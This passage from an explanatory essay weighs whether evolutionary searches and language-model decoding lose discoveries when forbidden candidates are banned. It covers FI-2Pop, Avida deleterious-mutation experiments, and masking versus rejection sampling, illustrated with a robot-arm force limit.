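About three of the 50 offspring of infeasible parents were feasible in each generation, so forbidden candidates produced permitted ones throughout the run. These feasible offspring had to compete for places in the feasible population, and those that survived still tended to differ from the candidates already there. Kimbrough and colleagues suggest that this variety may partly explain the algorithm's good record, because genetic algorithms often fail when their candidates become too similar too early. They add that only experience can show how often the extra variety helps.

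The two populations also moved closer together as both approached the boundary, the infeasible one through selection on the violation measure and the feasible one through selection on the objective. This is useful when the best design is at the boundary, but crowding there would be a safety problem if the gate measured imprecisely. The infeasible population also gained candidates with good objective values, including one at generation 236 that beat the optimum by breaking a single constraint. Kimbrough and colleagues attribute this to offspring that kept arriving from the feasible population, since selection among infeasible candidates ignored the objective.

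An infeasible population can preserve a useful pattern that the feasible population loses. The optimal switch pattern, (1,1,0,1), first appeared at generation 20, in a feasible candidate whose continuous variables were far from their best settings. That candidate's value was 8.01, worse than the 7.30 of a feasible candidate in the initial population, and the feasible population soon lost the pattern. At generation 26, the pattern appeared among the infeasible candidates, where it was present in most later generations and in generally growing numbers. The new carrier's *x*₃ matched that of the earlier feasible candidate to all 16 decimal places, so the two almost certainly share an ancestor. The pattern therefore probably survived by passing into the infeasible population, where a poor objective value was no disadvantage.

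The run created 100 offspring per generation, or 500,000 in all, and the rates in the table imply that slightly more than half were infeasible. Testing them in a simulator uses only computing time, but the same search on a real floor would run more than 250,000 controllers that break the limit.

### How far one run can be trusted

This is one run on one problem. Kimbrough and colleagues call it typical, say that the algorithm solves Yuan reliably with other random numbers, and did not tune its settings to the problem. But the optimum lies at the limit of five constraints, which is about as favourable as possible for an algorithm that searches near the boundary. The history of the switches also does not show that the infeasible population was necessary, because four switches have only 16 possible settings and mutation could easily have recreated the lost pattern among the feasible candidates.

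In *Exploring the Evolutionary Details of a Feasible-Infeasible Two-Population GA*, Kimbrough, Lu and Wood (2004) report that on several other test problems, useful material arose in either population and typically spread to both. In the 2003 paper, Kimbrough and colleagues recorded whether each feasible candidate had any infeasible ancestor. In a representative case, all the feasible candidates had one before generation 20. This is only limited evidence that infeasible candidates helped, because ancestry spreads very quickly in a small population with two-parent crossover. One successful newcomer could soon be an ancestor of every candidate while contributing very little to the final design.

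Keeping infeasible candidates is easiest to justify when feasible ones are hard to find. FI-2Pop can start with an empty feasible population, and on a model of a financial product it ran for more than 2,500 generations before it found its first feasible candidate. A search that started the same way under a strict death penalty would have had no candidates to breed from.

If the best design is deep inside the feasible region, the infeasible population may contribute nothing. Kimbrough and colleagues expect the search to be slower in that case, because half of its effort goes into that population, but they don't necessarily expect it to find worse designs. They worry more about problems that also have nearly optimal designs close to the boundary. FI-2Pop might settle on one of those and miss the true optimum, and they concede that the death penalty might do better on such problems. For the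 arm, this could happen if the fastest controller were very gentle and many slightly slower ones pressed almost as hard as *L* allows.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems add

David Wolpert and William Macready proved that any two *black-box* searches, which learn about a problem only by evaluating candidates, perform equally well when averaged over every possible objective. If one does better on some problems, it must do worse on others, and neither beats random search overall. This result, the *no-free-lunch theorem*, seems to make it pointless to argue about which method is best.

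Schuhmacher, Vose and Whitley later showed that this holds for a narrower set of problems exactly when the set is *closed under permutation*. This means that shuffling the values of any objective in the set among the candidates gives an objective that is also in the set.

Kimbrough and colleagues proved that a fixed constraint breaks this symmetry. For example, if there are two candidates, *a* and *b*, and an objective gives each of them either 0 or 1, there are four possible objectives. Without a constraint, each candidate averages 0.5 across them, so it doesn't matter which one a search tries first. If *b* is infeasible in every problem and has a penalty of 1, the possible pairs of values for *a* and *b* become (0,−1), (0,0), (1,−1) and (1,0). Swapping the values in (1,−1) gives (−1,1), which is not on the list, so the set is no longer closed under swapping. Now *a* averages 0.5 and *b*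 averages −0.5, and a search that tries *a* first does better on average.

One of their theorems covers penalty functions in general. Another covers a function that represents FI-2Pop by scoring feasible candidates on their objective value and infeasible ones only on their constraint violation. Both theorems require the constraint to stay the same from problem to problem and to treat at least two candidates differently. If the constraints can vary as freely as the objectives, the no-free-lunch result applies again. The theorems apply to the contact-force limit if the company holds both the limit and the tests fixed while it varies what it wants from the arm.

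The theorems show that one method can be better than another on average when the constraint is fixed. They do not show that FI-2Pop is better than any other method, and Kimbrough and colleagues say it is unknown whether it beats random search on average for a given constraint. The theorems also don't favour FI-2Pop over the death penalty, because the result for penalty functions holds for a penalty of any size, including one so large that no infeasible candidate survives. In the small example, the advantage comes entirely from knowing that *b* is forbidden, and *b* has no descendants that could turn out to be useful. Only experiments that run both rules on the same problems can therefore show whether forbidden candidates are worth keeping as parents.

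## Estimating what a ban costs in discovery

How much a search loses by discarding every forbidden candidate depends on how often it would have needed one as a parent. Nobody knows this in advance for a real search, but we can calculate it for a small artificial one.

### A gap of three bits

Suppose each candidate is a string of 20 bits. Strings that begin with 000 or 111 are feasible, and strings with any of the six mixed beginnings are not. The search starts from a string that begins with 000, and the best strings begin with 111. To make an offspring, the search copies the parent and flips each bit with a probability of 1/20. The other 17 bits already have their best values, so the search rejects any offspring in which one of them has changed.

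For the robot arm, 000 could be the controller that reaches slowly and 111 the one that swings fast and brakes early. The mixed strings would be intermediate versions that hit too hard.

Under the death penalty, the search has to cross the gap in a single jump. An offspring must flip all three bits and leave the other 17 alone, which has a probability of

(1/20)³ × (19/20)¹⁷ ≈ 0.0000523.

That is about 1 in 19,100, so the search needs about 19,100 tries on average.

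Now suppose the search keeps each infeasible intermediate as its next parent and never undoes a step. The chance of flipping one particular bit and no other is (1/20) × (19/20)¹⁹ ≈ 0.0189, or 1 in 53. The first step can flip any of the three bits, so it takes 53/3 ≈ 17.7 tries on average. The second can flip either of the remaining two and takes 53/2 ≈ 26.5, and the last takes 53. The total is about 97 tries, so the ban makes the search almost 200 times slower.

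It is generous to assume that the search never undoes a step, because nothing inside the gap tells it which way leads to 111. If it accepts every single-bit change among the three, backwards as readily as forwards, the average rises to about 177 tries. The same calculation for gaps of other widths gives these averages:

| Width of the gap in bits | Direct jump | Step by step, no step undone | Step by step, steps undone freely |
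|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,007 | 80 | 106 |
| 3 | 19,133 | 97 | 177 |
| 4 | 363,531 | 110 | 283 |
| 6 | 131 million | 130 | 735 |

Each extra bit in the gap makes the direct jump take 19 times longer, while the stepwise searches slow down far less. If a test in the simulator takes one second, a search under the death penalty crosses a two-bit gap in about 17 minutes on average, a delay the company might never notice. The same search would need more than four years to cross a six-bit gap, while a search moving at random through forbidden strings would cross it in about 12 minutes.

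The death penalty also makes the search test more forbidden candidates in this example. About 14% of the offspring of a 000 string have a mixed beginning, so a search that needs 19,100 tries produces and discards about 2,700 forbidden strings. The search that keeps them needs only 97 tries in total. If each test of a forbidden controller on a real floor risked an injury, a rule that only stopped violent controllers from becoming parents could cause more injuries before the search succeeded than having no rule.

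### How the violation measure can remove the gain

Keeping infeasible candidates helps only if the search doesn't select against the ones it needs. Suppose the violation measure is 1 for a string with one changed bit and 2 for a string with two. For the arm, the controller would hit harder and harder as the swing speeds up, until the early braking is complete and the force drops below *L*.

A search with a single current candidate might accept a change only if the violation does not increase. Every mixed string has a larger violation than the feasible starting string, so this search never enters the gap. It can cross it only by the direct jump, so the whole gain is lost.

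A search loses most of the gain from keeping infeasible candidates if it holds them in a separate population and trims them by violation, as FI-2Pop does. Feasible parents keep producing strings with one changed bit, which crowd out the strings with two. The search then has to flip the last two bits together, which takes about 1,007 tries on top of the 17.7 for the first step. This is still faster than the death penalty, but it takes over ten times as long as a search that keeps every intermediate.

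Measuring the violation as the number of bits separating a string from the nearest feasible one would avoid the problem. All six mixed beginnings would then have a violation of 1, so the violation would not steer the search toward those near its starting point. But this measure requires knowing where the feasible strings are, which nobody knows for the arm.

### Evolution without deleterious mutations

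The bit string was built to have a gap, and real searches may not have one. Biologists have a similar question about evolution. They call a mutation *deleterious* if it lowers the fitness of the organism that carries it, and a *fitness valley* is where a population would have to pass through less fit forms to reach a fitter one. *Game changing mutation* defines a valley by two fitness peaks, the second higher than the first, that are at least two mutations apart and have no other peak on a shortest route between them. The traditional view is that selection removes deleterious mutations before they can lead to anything beneficial.

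Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013), in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, tested this by banning harmful mutations in Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves and compete for processor time. Nobody could run this experiment on living organisms, because they would have to measure each mutation's effect before deciding whether to allow it. Lenski, a microbial ecologist at Michigan State University, listed the idea among his "impossible" experiments in the magazine-style article *Digital Evolution*.

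*On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations*, Covert's doctoral dissertation (2010), describes the experiments at length. Each population started from one program that could only copy itself, and could grow to 10,000 programs. A program had 50 instructions, and each time it divided there was a 25% chance that one instruction in the copy would change. Each version of the experiment used 50 populations, which evolved for about 45,000 generations.

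A program's fitness is the speed at which Avida runs it, divided by the time it needs to copy itself. Avida runs programs faster if they perform any of nine logical operations on binary numbers. The two simplest operations each double the speed. The hardest, EQU, checks whether two bits are equal and multiplies the speed by 32. A program that performs all nine runs 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, times as fast as one that performs none. A population that never discovers EQU therefore misses a 32-fold gain in speed.

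To enforce the ban, Avida ran each mutant on a separate test processor and compared its fitness with its parent's. Covert dealt with deleterious mutants in two ways. *Reverting* restored the parent's program, which lowers the effective mutation rate and could slow evolution for that reason alone. *Replacing* restored the parent's program and mutated it again, up to 100 times, until an allowed mutation turned up. This keeps the mutation rate the same but increases the share of lethal mutations, which leave a program unable to reproduce. Covert therefore also ran a version that replaced both lethal and deleterious mutations, leaving only neutral and beneficial ones. Two further versions, one for each method, allowed mutations that changed fitness by less than 1%.

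All five bans led to significantly lower final fitness than in the control populations, where every kind of mutation could occur. The effects of the five bans did not differ significantly from one another. The side effects are unlikely to explain the loss, because it also appeared in the version that gave the populations only neutral and beneficial mutations.

The size of the loss is less clear. In a blog post about the later paper, Covert describes the fitness of the normal populations as "much much higher". The dissertation plots final fitness relative to the ancestor on a logarithmic scale from a hundred to a hundred million, and its statistical tests compare ranks. The tests give good evidence that the bans lowered final fitness, but they don't give a figure that a designer could apply to another search.

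Under each of the five bans, at least one population still matched the fitness of the best control population. Populations could therefore reach that fitness without any deleterious step, but the bans made them less likely to do so.

Covert repeated the experiment with other kinds of mutation. Banning lethal mutations made no significant difference (*P* = 0.161), as expected, because a program that cannot reproduce leaves no descendants. Banning neutral mutations lowered the median fitness in all five versions, but the drop was significant in only three. Banning both neutral and deleterious mutations was much worse than banning neutral ones alone. When only one of these two kinds was banned, populations seem to have made partial use of the other.

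This matters to a designer who adds restrictions one at a time. A force limit might barely reduce what the arm search discovers as long as the search can drift among equally good gentle controllers. If the company later saves storage by keeping only controllers that beat their parents, the same limit could greatly reduce the search's discoveries.

### The few mutations that mattered

The researchers also looked for deleterious mutations that had helped. In each control population, they traced the line of descent from the original ancestor to the most successful program, then undid each deleterious mutation on that line to see what would have happened without it. Covert reports only 36 mutations that later changes had more than compensated for, 11 of which proved necessary for the population's continued evolution.

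These numbers are tiny compared with the more than five billion mutants that the 50 control populations would have produced between them with the dissertation's settings. Since the 11 necessary mutations can have occurred in at most 11 populations, at least 39 of the 50 got as far as they did without one. The loss from the ban may therefore have been heavily concentrated in a minority of populations, though some of the other 25 compensated mutations may also have helped without being necessary.

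Covert adds that it is impossible to predict which deleterious mutation will prove useful. A designer who wants the benefit therefore can't keep the ban and make exceptions for promising candidates. The search has to keep many candidates that the ban would exclude, even though almost all of them will lead to nothing useful.

One case from Covert's dissertation shows how losing fitness can help. An earlier mutation had made a program copy itself slightly faster, and it spread to over 10,000 programs. But this improvement made it difficult, perhaps impossible, to evolve EQU. The "deleterious" mutation overwrote the improvement, which slowed the program somewhat but made EQU reachable again. Similarly, a controller tuned very finely for a slow reach might have to get worse before it can develop a fast one.

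To test whether such a mutation was a real stepping stone or a lucky accident, Covert restarted evolution many times from the program that carried it and from that program's parent, with all further deleterious mutations switched off. If it was a stepping stone, the populations that started with it should end up fitter than those that started from the parent.

*From Bad to Good* (Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers, 2006) had earlier reported something similar in simulated RNA molecules. Mutations that were deleterious at first accumulated almost as fast as beneficial ones without holding back adaptation, partly because many became advantageous as they spread. Covert points out that this identified a way for deleterious mutations to succeed but did not show that they changed the long-term outcome. The ban experiments provide that evidence, at least for Avida.

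Covert and colleagues found that the benefit shrank or vanished when they raised or lowered the mutation rate substantially, but persisted when they let the programs exchange genetic material. A low rate probably hurts because selection eliminates the deleterious mutant before a second mutation can rescue it. A high rate might hurt partly because it reduces the stepwise route's advantage over the direct jump, as the bit string illustrates. If each bit flips with a probability of 3/20 instead of 1/20, the average wait for the direct jump falls from about 19,100 tries to about 4,700, while the wait for the stepwise crossing rises from 97 to 268 because more offspring spoil one of the other 17 bits. The ban then makes the search about 18 times slower instead of almost 200 times.

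### What the theory adds

Avida's results come from one system. *On the usefulness of infeasible solutions in evolutionary search* (Yu and Zhou, 2008) mathematically derives two conditions, one sufficient and one necessary, for infeasible candidates to be useful. Using them is certain to help if a problem meets the sufficient condition and cannot help if it fails the necessary one. The conditions don't settle whether it helps on problems that meet only the necessary one.

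They also proved that using infeasible candidates can make a hard problem easy for an evolutionary algorithm. A problem is easy here if the average time to solve it grows at most polynomially with its size. It is hard if that time grows faster than any polynomial, in which case a modest increase in size can make the problem impractical to solve.

A version of the bit string behaves this way if the gap is always half the length of the string. The time for a direct jump then grows faster than exponentially. If the search keeps every intermediate and never undoes a step, the time grows only slightly faster than the length of the string. But keeping the intermediates doesn't make the problem easy unless something also steers the search across the gap. A search that wanders blindly eventually takes nearly twice as long for each extra bit of width.

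An earlier theoretical analysis of two simple test problems concluded that letting infeasible candidates persist could either help or hinder the search, depending on the problem. In *Usefulness of infeasible solutions in evolutionary search* (2013), While and Hingston reinterpreted such work. They used new experiments and mathematics to argue that the effect on the probability of finding the best solution mattered more than the effect on how running time grows with problem size.

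The difference matters in practice because real searches stop when money or time runs out. Suppose the company can afford 1,000 tests on the three-bit problem. Under the death penalty, its search has about a 5% chance of reaching a string that begins with 111. If it keeps the intermediates, the chance is over 99%, even if it undoes steps freely. Both searches would take the same time and return a feasible string, so someone who compared only running times would not notice the ban's effect.

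Covert's results fit this interpretation quite well. The best population under each ban equalled the best control population, but the typical one did worse. A company that ran its search only once under a ban might get lucky and conclude that the ban had not hindered discovery.

While and Hingston also tested a *multi-objective* method, which treats satisfying the constraint as a separate goal instead of folding it into one score. It did better than the single-score methods on an additional test problem. So even when infeasible candidates help a search, a penalty function may not be the best way to use them.

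### From deleterious and infeasible to unsafe

The Avida experiments concern deleterious candidates, and the theory concerns infeasible ones. Neither property is the same as being unsafe, so these results don't establish that banning unsafe candidates would cripple a search.

Whether a candidate is deleterious depends on how its score compares with its parent's. Suppose the score measures only speed, and a parent controller makes 12 handovers a minute with a peak force below *L*. An offspring with the same peak force that makes only 10 is feasible but deleterious. Another makes 14 but exceeds *L*, so it is infeasible even though it scores higher than its parent. Covert's ban would remove the slower offspring and keep the faster one, while a force limit would do the opposite.

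The Avida experiments are therefore direct evidence about searches that reject worse scores. They bear on a safety limit only if the limit blocks routes that the search needs. That could happen with the arm, if every path from the slow reach to the fast swing runs through controllers that hit too hard. But those controllers could equally all be in a region that leads to nothing useful, and then banning them would hinder discovery very little.

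The two kinds of ban also differ in how much they remove. Most mutations in Avida are deleterious or lethal, so Covert's ban removed a very large share of the possible mutations. Many safety limits are narrower. In a search for better sorting programs, for example, a rule against opening network connections might affect a handful of candidates, and few good sorting programs are likely to descend from one that needed a network connection.

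Whether a candidate is unsafe also depends on where it runs, and a measured constraint can miss the danger. The controller that pushes hard only when a second person reaches in counts as feasible in every test, so a ban on infeasible candidates would leave it in the search.

The ban was possible in these experiments because all the candidates were harmless. A self-copying program in Avida could not damage anything outside Avida. Covert's system had to run a mutant on the test processor to find out whether it was deleterious, and when it replaced mutations, it might test many forbidden mutants before it found an allowed one. A company that tests on the real floor couldn't do this and would have to predict the force instead.

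The predictions would sometimes be wrong. A cautious predictor would reject many gentle controllers that looked violent, so the ban would cover more than the company intended and could prevent more discoveries than the experiments suggest. A more lenient predictor would prevent fewer discoveries but let some violent controllers through to the test. None of these experiments measures that trade-off.

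In Covert's control populations, the deleterious mutations that remained in the final programs had become beneficial because of later mutations. If a violent swing became acceptable in the same way, it would still be in the finished controller, made gentle by early braking. A worn brake could then make it violent again. A controller that had always moved slowly would have no violent swing to restrain. This is a reason to test the finished controller with its braking impaired, but it doesn't mean the company should ban violent ancestors.

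### Signs of a costly ban

A ban is likely to prevent few discoveries if the candidates it removes would have had no useful descendants. Controllers that crash before they move the arm are among the clearest cases, and resemble Avida's lethal mutations. A ban is also likely to prevent few discoveries if the search can move between good permitted designs in small permitted steps.

The company can look for gaps before it starts. It probably has a few good controllers from different families, perhaps written by different engineers. It can change one into another a few settings at a time in the simulator and record the force at each stage. If the force stays below *L* for many orders of changes, a ban will probably do little harm to discovery. If the force goes above *L* for a long stretch in every order, a ban is likely to do much more harm. A company with only one family of controllers cannot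 make this check, and it may know least about the most important gaps, those that lead to designs nobody has thought of.

The width of a gap matters only relative to the size of the changes the search makes. The bit string changes one bit at a time on average. A search in which a language model rewrites whole sections of a controller might add the fast swing and the early braking together, and so cross the gap without ever producing the violent version. A ban that severely limits discovery with one way of generating candidates may therefore have little effect with another.

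How the violation changes along the route also matters. If the force rises steadily towards the middle of the gap, a search that favours small violations will tend to stay near the edge. The company would then gain little by keeping infeasible controllers unless it changed how the search chooses among them.

The best evidence would come from a trial of the ban itself, in the simulator:

1. Run the search many times with the ban and many times without it, allowing the same number of tests in each run.
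2. Compare the share of runs that find a feasible controller above some target speed. Average running time can hide the cost, and so can the best result from each group.
3. In the runs without the ban, trace the ancestors of the successful controllers and note which were infeasible.
4. Restart the search from each of these infeasible ancestors and from its last feasible ancestor, with the ban on for all later offspring. If the restarts from the infeasible one do clearly better, it was probably a real stepping stone.

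The last step follows Covert's method of replaying evolution, except that the restart must let the infeasible ancestor have offspring, even though the ban applies to everything after it. If reaching a feasible descendant takes more than one further change, this test will miss the stepping stone, and the company would have to lift the ban for a few generations.

A trial with only a few runs could easily miss the effect. The Avida experiments found 11 necessary deleterious mutations across 50 control populations, so at most 22% of the populations depended on one. If that proportion held in the trial, five runs without the ban would include no such case at least 29% of the time. With 20 runs, that chance would be under 1% if the proportion were 22%, but higher if several of the 11 mutations had occurred in the same population, because fewer populations would then have depended on one.

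The company should also choose the target speed before the trial. A ban may not hinder the search if the target is only slightly faster than the present controller, because the search can probably get there by refining the slow family. The same ban might make it almost impossible to double the speed. An open-ended search has no target, so it would be better to compare how many distinct kinds of permitted controller each group of runs finds.

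Such a trial is possible only if forbidden candidates are harmless to create and test. If the search were for biological designs and the forbidden ones were dangerous even to store, the runs without the ban would create what the designer wants to prevent. The designer could still try both rules on a harmless problem with a similar structure, but the estimate would depend on the gaps being similar too, and nobody knows whether they are.

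## Restricting every step of a language model or only its answer

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it knows, and a program draws the next one. Programmers often need the text in a strict form, such as *JSON*, a format of labelled fields that other software can read. They can enforce the form at every step, which is an exploration constraint, or check only the finished text, which is an output gate. Malformed text is harmless, so researchers can compare the two rules directly.

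*Constrained decoding*, or masking, restricts the model at every step. Before drawing each token, the program removes every token that would make a permitted text impossible and scales up the probabilities of the rest. In *rejection sampling*, the model writes freely, and the program checks only the finished text. If the text breaks the rule, the program discards it and has the model write another.

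### A four-token example

Suppose a model writes a motion plan for the robot arm as four tokens, each *slow* or *fast*. The company permits every plan that starts slow, but it permits a plan that starts fast only if the other three tokens are slow. The model starts slow or fast with equal probability, and after a fast start it picks *fast* 90% of the time at each later step.

Under rejection, half of all attempts start slow and pass. The only permitted plan with a fast start has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.0005. An attempt therefore passes with probability 0.5005, so the company needs about two attempts on average. Of the plans that pass, only about 0.1% (0.0005/0.5005) start fast.

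The mask removes nothing at the first step, because both tokens can still lead to a permitted plan. Half of the plans therefore start with *fast*. In those plans, the mask removes *fast* at each later step, so they all end up as *fast, slow, slow, slow*.

| Method | Fast, slow, slow, slow | Plans that start slow | Forbidden plans | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One free attempt, unchecked | 0.05% | 50% | 49.95% | 1 |
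| Rejection | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0% | 2 |
| Masking | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1 |

Both methods return only permitted plans, but masking produces the fast start 500 times as often. The mask depends on whether a permitted ending exists, not on how likely the model was to write it. If *P(w)* is the model's probability for a permitted text *w*, rejection returns *w* with probability *P(w)*/*Z*, where *Z* is the total probability of all permitted texts. Masking returns it with probability *P(w)*/(*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × …), where *Z*ₜ is the total probability of the tokens the mask allows at step *t* of writing *w*. This product is 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 for the fast start and 1 for any slow start.

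Rejection can take a lot of computation. If the model started fast 99% of the time, it would need about 91 attempts per permitted plan. Longer texts need even more attempts. If each token independently had a 99% chance of obeying the rule, a text of 1,000 tokens would pass about once in 23,000 attempts. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) attributes the rise of constrained decoding to this inefficiency. If the gate is imperfect, each new attempt is also another chance for it to release a bad text.

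### The distortion in real models

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect with a rule much like the one for the motion plans. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1. Without restrictions, the model does this about 90% of the time. They imposed a rule that permitted only 00000 and the five-digit strings starting with 1. Under masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because any string that started with 0 had to become 00000.

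Their remedy keeps the mask but adjusts the probabilities using earlier samples. Each time the model writes a text, the program records how much probability the mask removed after each beginning of that text, and makes those beginnings less likely in future. In the four-token example, a single plan with a fast start would correct the odds. Longer texts have far more possible beginnings, so the correction can be very slow.

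Park and colleagues tested the corrected method with the model Mistral-7B on 30 small programming problems and six sentences to parse, drawing 2,000 samples for each. On the programming problems, the samples came closer to the model's own distribution over permitted texts, but the method solved almost the same set of problems as plain masking. On one problem it gave 1,588 correct samples to plain masking's 12. On another, where plain masking happened to favour the most likely output, it gave 69 to plain masking's 363. Plain masking therefore does distort the output, but this doesn't always make the answers worse. In the motion example, the distortion would help if the fast start were the best plan.

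### When the format displaces the reasoning

Language models often do better on hard questions if they write out their reasoning before they answer. A format that applies from the first token can interfere with this. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) brought the problem to wide attention with tests on five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in ordinary text and 49.3% when the prompt asked for JSON with particular fields. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.1% to 48.9%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 89%. On some classification tasks, where the model only has to choose from a list, a strict format improved the scores.

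These GSM8K figures come from instructions in the prompt, without a mask, so they don't isolate the effect of restricting each step. Tam and colleagues also tested a "JSON mode" offered by model providers. One of the worst results there was GPT-3.5 Turbo's on joining the last letters of several names, which they attributed to the model putting the answer before the reasoning every time. When they later tried GPT-4o mini with a strictly enforced format, it scored 91.7% on GSM8K, compared with 94.6% in ordinary text, but it did slightly better with the format on the last-letter task.

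Will Kurt of .txt, a company that makes tools for constrained decoding, published a rebuttal. Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, objected that the two sides of the comparison had different prompts. One JSON-mode prompt told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. Kurt reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, and masking came out ahead on all of them:

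| Task | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

Kurt's company has a commercial interest in the result, and the gains are small. On the 150 last-letter questions, a gain of four percentage points is six answers. Both last-letter scores come from prompts that asked for JSON, so comparing them shows the effect of the mask but not the accuracy lost by asking for JSON. The criticism of the prompts is still sound, and it undermines the 2024 paper as evidence against masking.

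### Free reasoning and a restricted answer

Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CRANE*, separated the reasoning from the answer. They first proved that a rule permitting only a finite set of final answers, such as yes and no, can reduce a model's problem-solving ability. Such a rule limits the model to a fixed number of steps, however large the problem. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, the model then cannot solve some problems that it could solve with enough written steps, such as determining whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links. The proof does not cover formats that permit unlimited text, such as JSON with a field for reasoning.

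Their method, CRANE, lets the model write freely until it produces a marker that opens a formal expression. The mask applies from there to the closing marker. They tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of word problems in which variables replace the numbers and the answer is a formula. These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the nine models:

| Model | Answer only, free | Answer only, masked | Reasoning and answer, both free | Free reasoning, masked answer (CRANE) |
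|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21 | 22 | 26 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12 | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 42 | 42 | 42 | 45 |
| QwQ-32B | 37 | 38 | 43 | 46 |

Masking made little difference when the model gave only an answer. The average over all nine models was 27.0% without the mask and 28.3% with it. CRANE averaged 36.7%, so masking the whole text hurt results mainly by preventing the reasoning. The reasoning is much like a stepping stone in evolutionary search, since it would be invalid as an answer but the valid answer builds on it.

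Masking every step does much less damage when the format leaves room for reasoning. Banerjee and colleagues also had three models translate logic exercises into formal notation, under a grammar that allowed reasoning in comments. Masking every step then beat unrestricted writing on all three models, with 39.4% against 32.0% on Llama 3.1 8B, for example. CRANE still did best, with 46.3%.

*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar method that lets the model reason freely until it produces a trigger token and applies the mask only after that.

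### Newer results

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separately measured how much models' scores fall when the prompt asks for a format and when a mask enforces it. Six open models averaged 61.5% on mathematics, science and logic questions in free text. Asking for a format reduced the average to 57.3%, and enforcing it with a mask reduced it further to 55.7%, so most of the loss came from the prompt.

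Results varied widely around the averages, by model and by format. On competition mathematics in JSON, Qwen3-8B lost 9 points from the request alone and almost 16 with the mask. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost nothing on average. GPT-5.4 nano gained 2 points on the same problems under a JSON mask but lost 59 under a mask for XML, another format of labelled fields. With the XML mask, it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation. Lee and colleagues think its training for structured output had concentrated on JSON.

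Letting the open models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second step recovered most of the loss. It significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened two. Training can also help. *GrammarRL* (2026) trained models to write under the mask and raised their scores by an average of 9.8 points on three tasks.

Other recent results are mixed. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (2026) reports no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios with GPT-4o. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026), masking a model's attempts to correct itself lowered accuracy from 50% to 38%. The mask made 23 correct answers wrong and 11 wrong answers correct, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

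The strongest defence of masking is in *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that masking the answer cannot make the correct answer less likely than in a single unconstrained attempt, as long as the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the mask permits the correct answer. This is because the mask removes only wrong tokens at each step towards the correct answer.

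The proof doesn't compare masking with rejection. Suppose the best motion plan is slow throughout and the model writes it 20% of the time. Masking also returns it 20% of the time, which is consistent with the proof, but rejection returns it 40% of the time because it discards every forbidden plan and tries again. A designer who can run the extra attempts may still do better with a check at the end.

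In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on open models, masking generally matched or beat free writing when the prompts were the same. The most consistent gains came from rules that excluded impossible answers, such as one requiring exactly four letters for four names. Rules about the reasoning had mixed effects. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on a mathematics competition by 6.6%. The researchers explain that such a rule may exclude good lines of reasoning, and that nobody can generally identify those beforehand.

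### From syntax to safety

Restricting a model's intermediate steps can therefore lower the quality of its permitted answers. The loss ranges from zero to tens of percentage points, depending on the format and the model. But the rules in these experiments concern syntax, so breaking one by omitting a bracket is not dangerous, and a valid JSON file can still contain a violent controller. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes a related failure in which small models give a wrong answer in a valid format.

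Syntax is also unusually easy to enforce at every step, because software can check whether an unfinished text can still be completed in a permitted way. Nobody can tell how much contact force a controller will produce by reading even its finished code, so a safety mask would have to be based on a guess from unfinished code. A check at the end can at least run the finished controller in a simulator.

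A safety rule might displace useful reasoning, as a strict format can. For example, to write a controller that brakes early, a model may first have to work out how hard the arm would hit without braking, and a ban on describing violent motions could prevent that. None of these experiments tests such a ban. Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results even to grammars that enforce correct program code, which are much closer to what they tested than a safety rule is.

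Leaving a model's reasoning unrestricted is harmless only while the reasoning remains text and the system doesn't run commands the model writes while reasoning.

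## Making the search itself harmless

A violent controller can't harm anyone until it runs. The containment condition, that nothing before the gate can cause the harm, therefore depends mostly on what happens when candidates run, although some are dangerous even to store. A company can avoid running the dangerous candidates, or it can run them where they do no damage.

### What the search has to run

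Some violations can be found from a candidate's description alone, for example by adding up the weights of the items in a knapsack or calculating a bracket's mass from its drawing. Programmers call this a *static check* when they inspect code without running it. If motor commands above a certain cap burn out the arm's motors, and every controller in the search lists its commands as plain numbers, a static check will find every controller that would damage the arm.

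With a limit like this, a search can breed from forbidden candidates without running any of them. FI-2Pop selects infeasible candidates on their violation alone, so no one has to measure a forbidden controller's speed. Kimbrough and colleagues calculated objective values for the infeasible candidates in the Yuan run, but only to study the algorithm. A run of the same size with a readable cap could produce more than 250,000 forbidden controllers and breed from some of them without damaging the motors. Penalty functions and stochastic ranking lack this advantage because they also compare infeasible candidates on the objective, and the company can measure a controller's speed only by running it.

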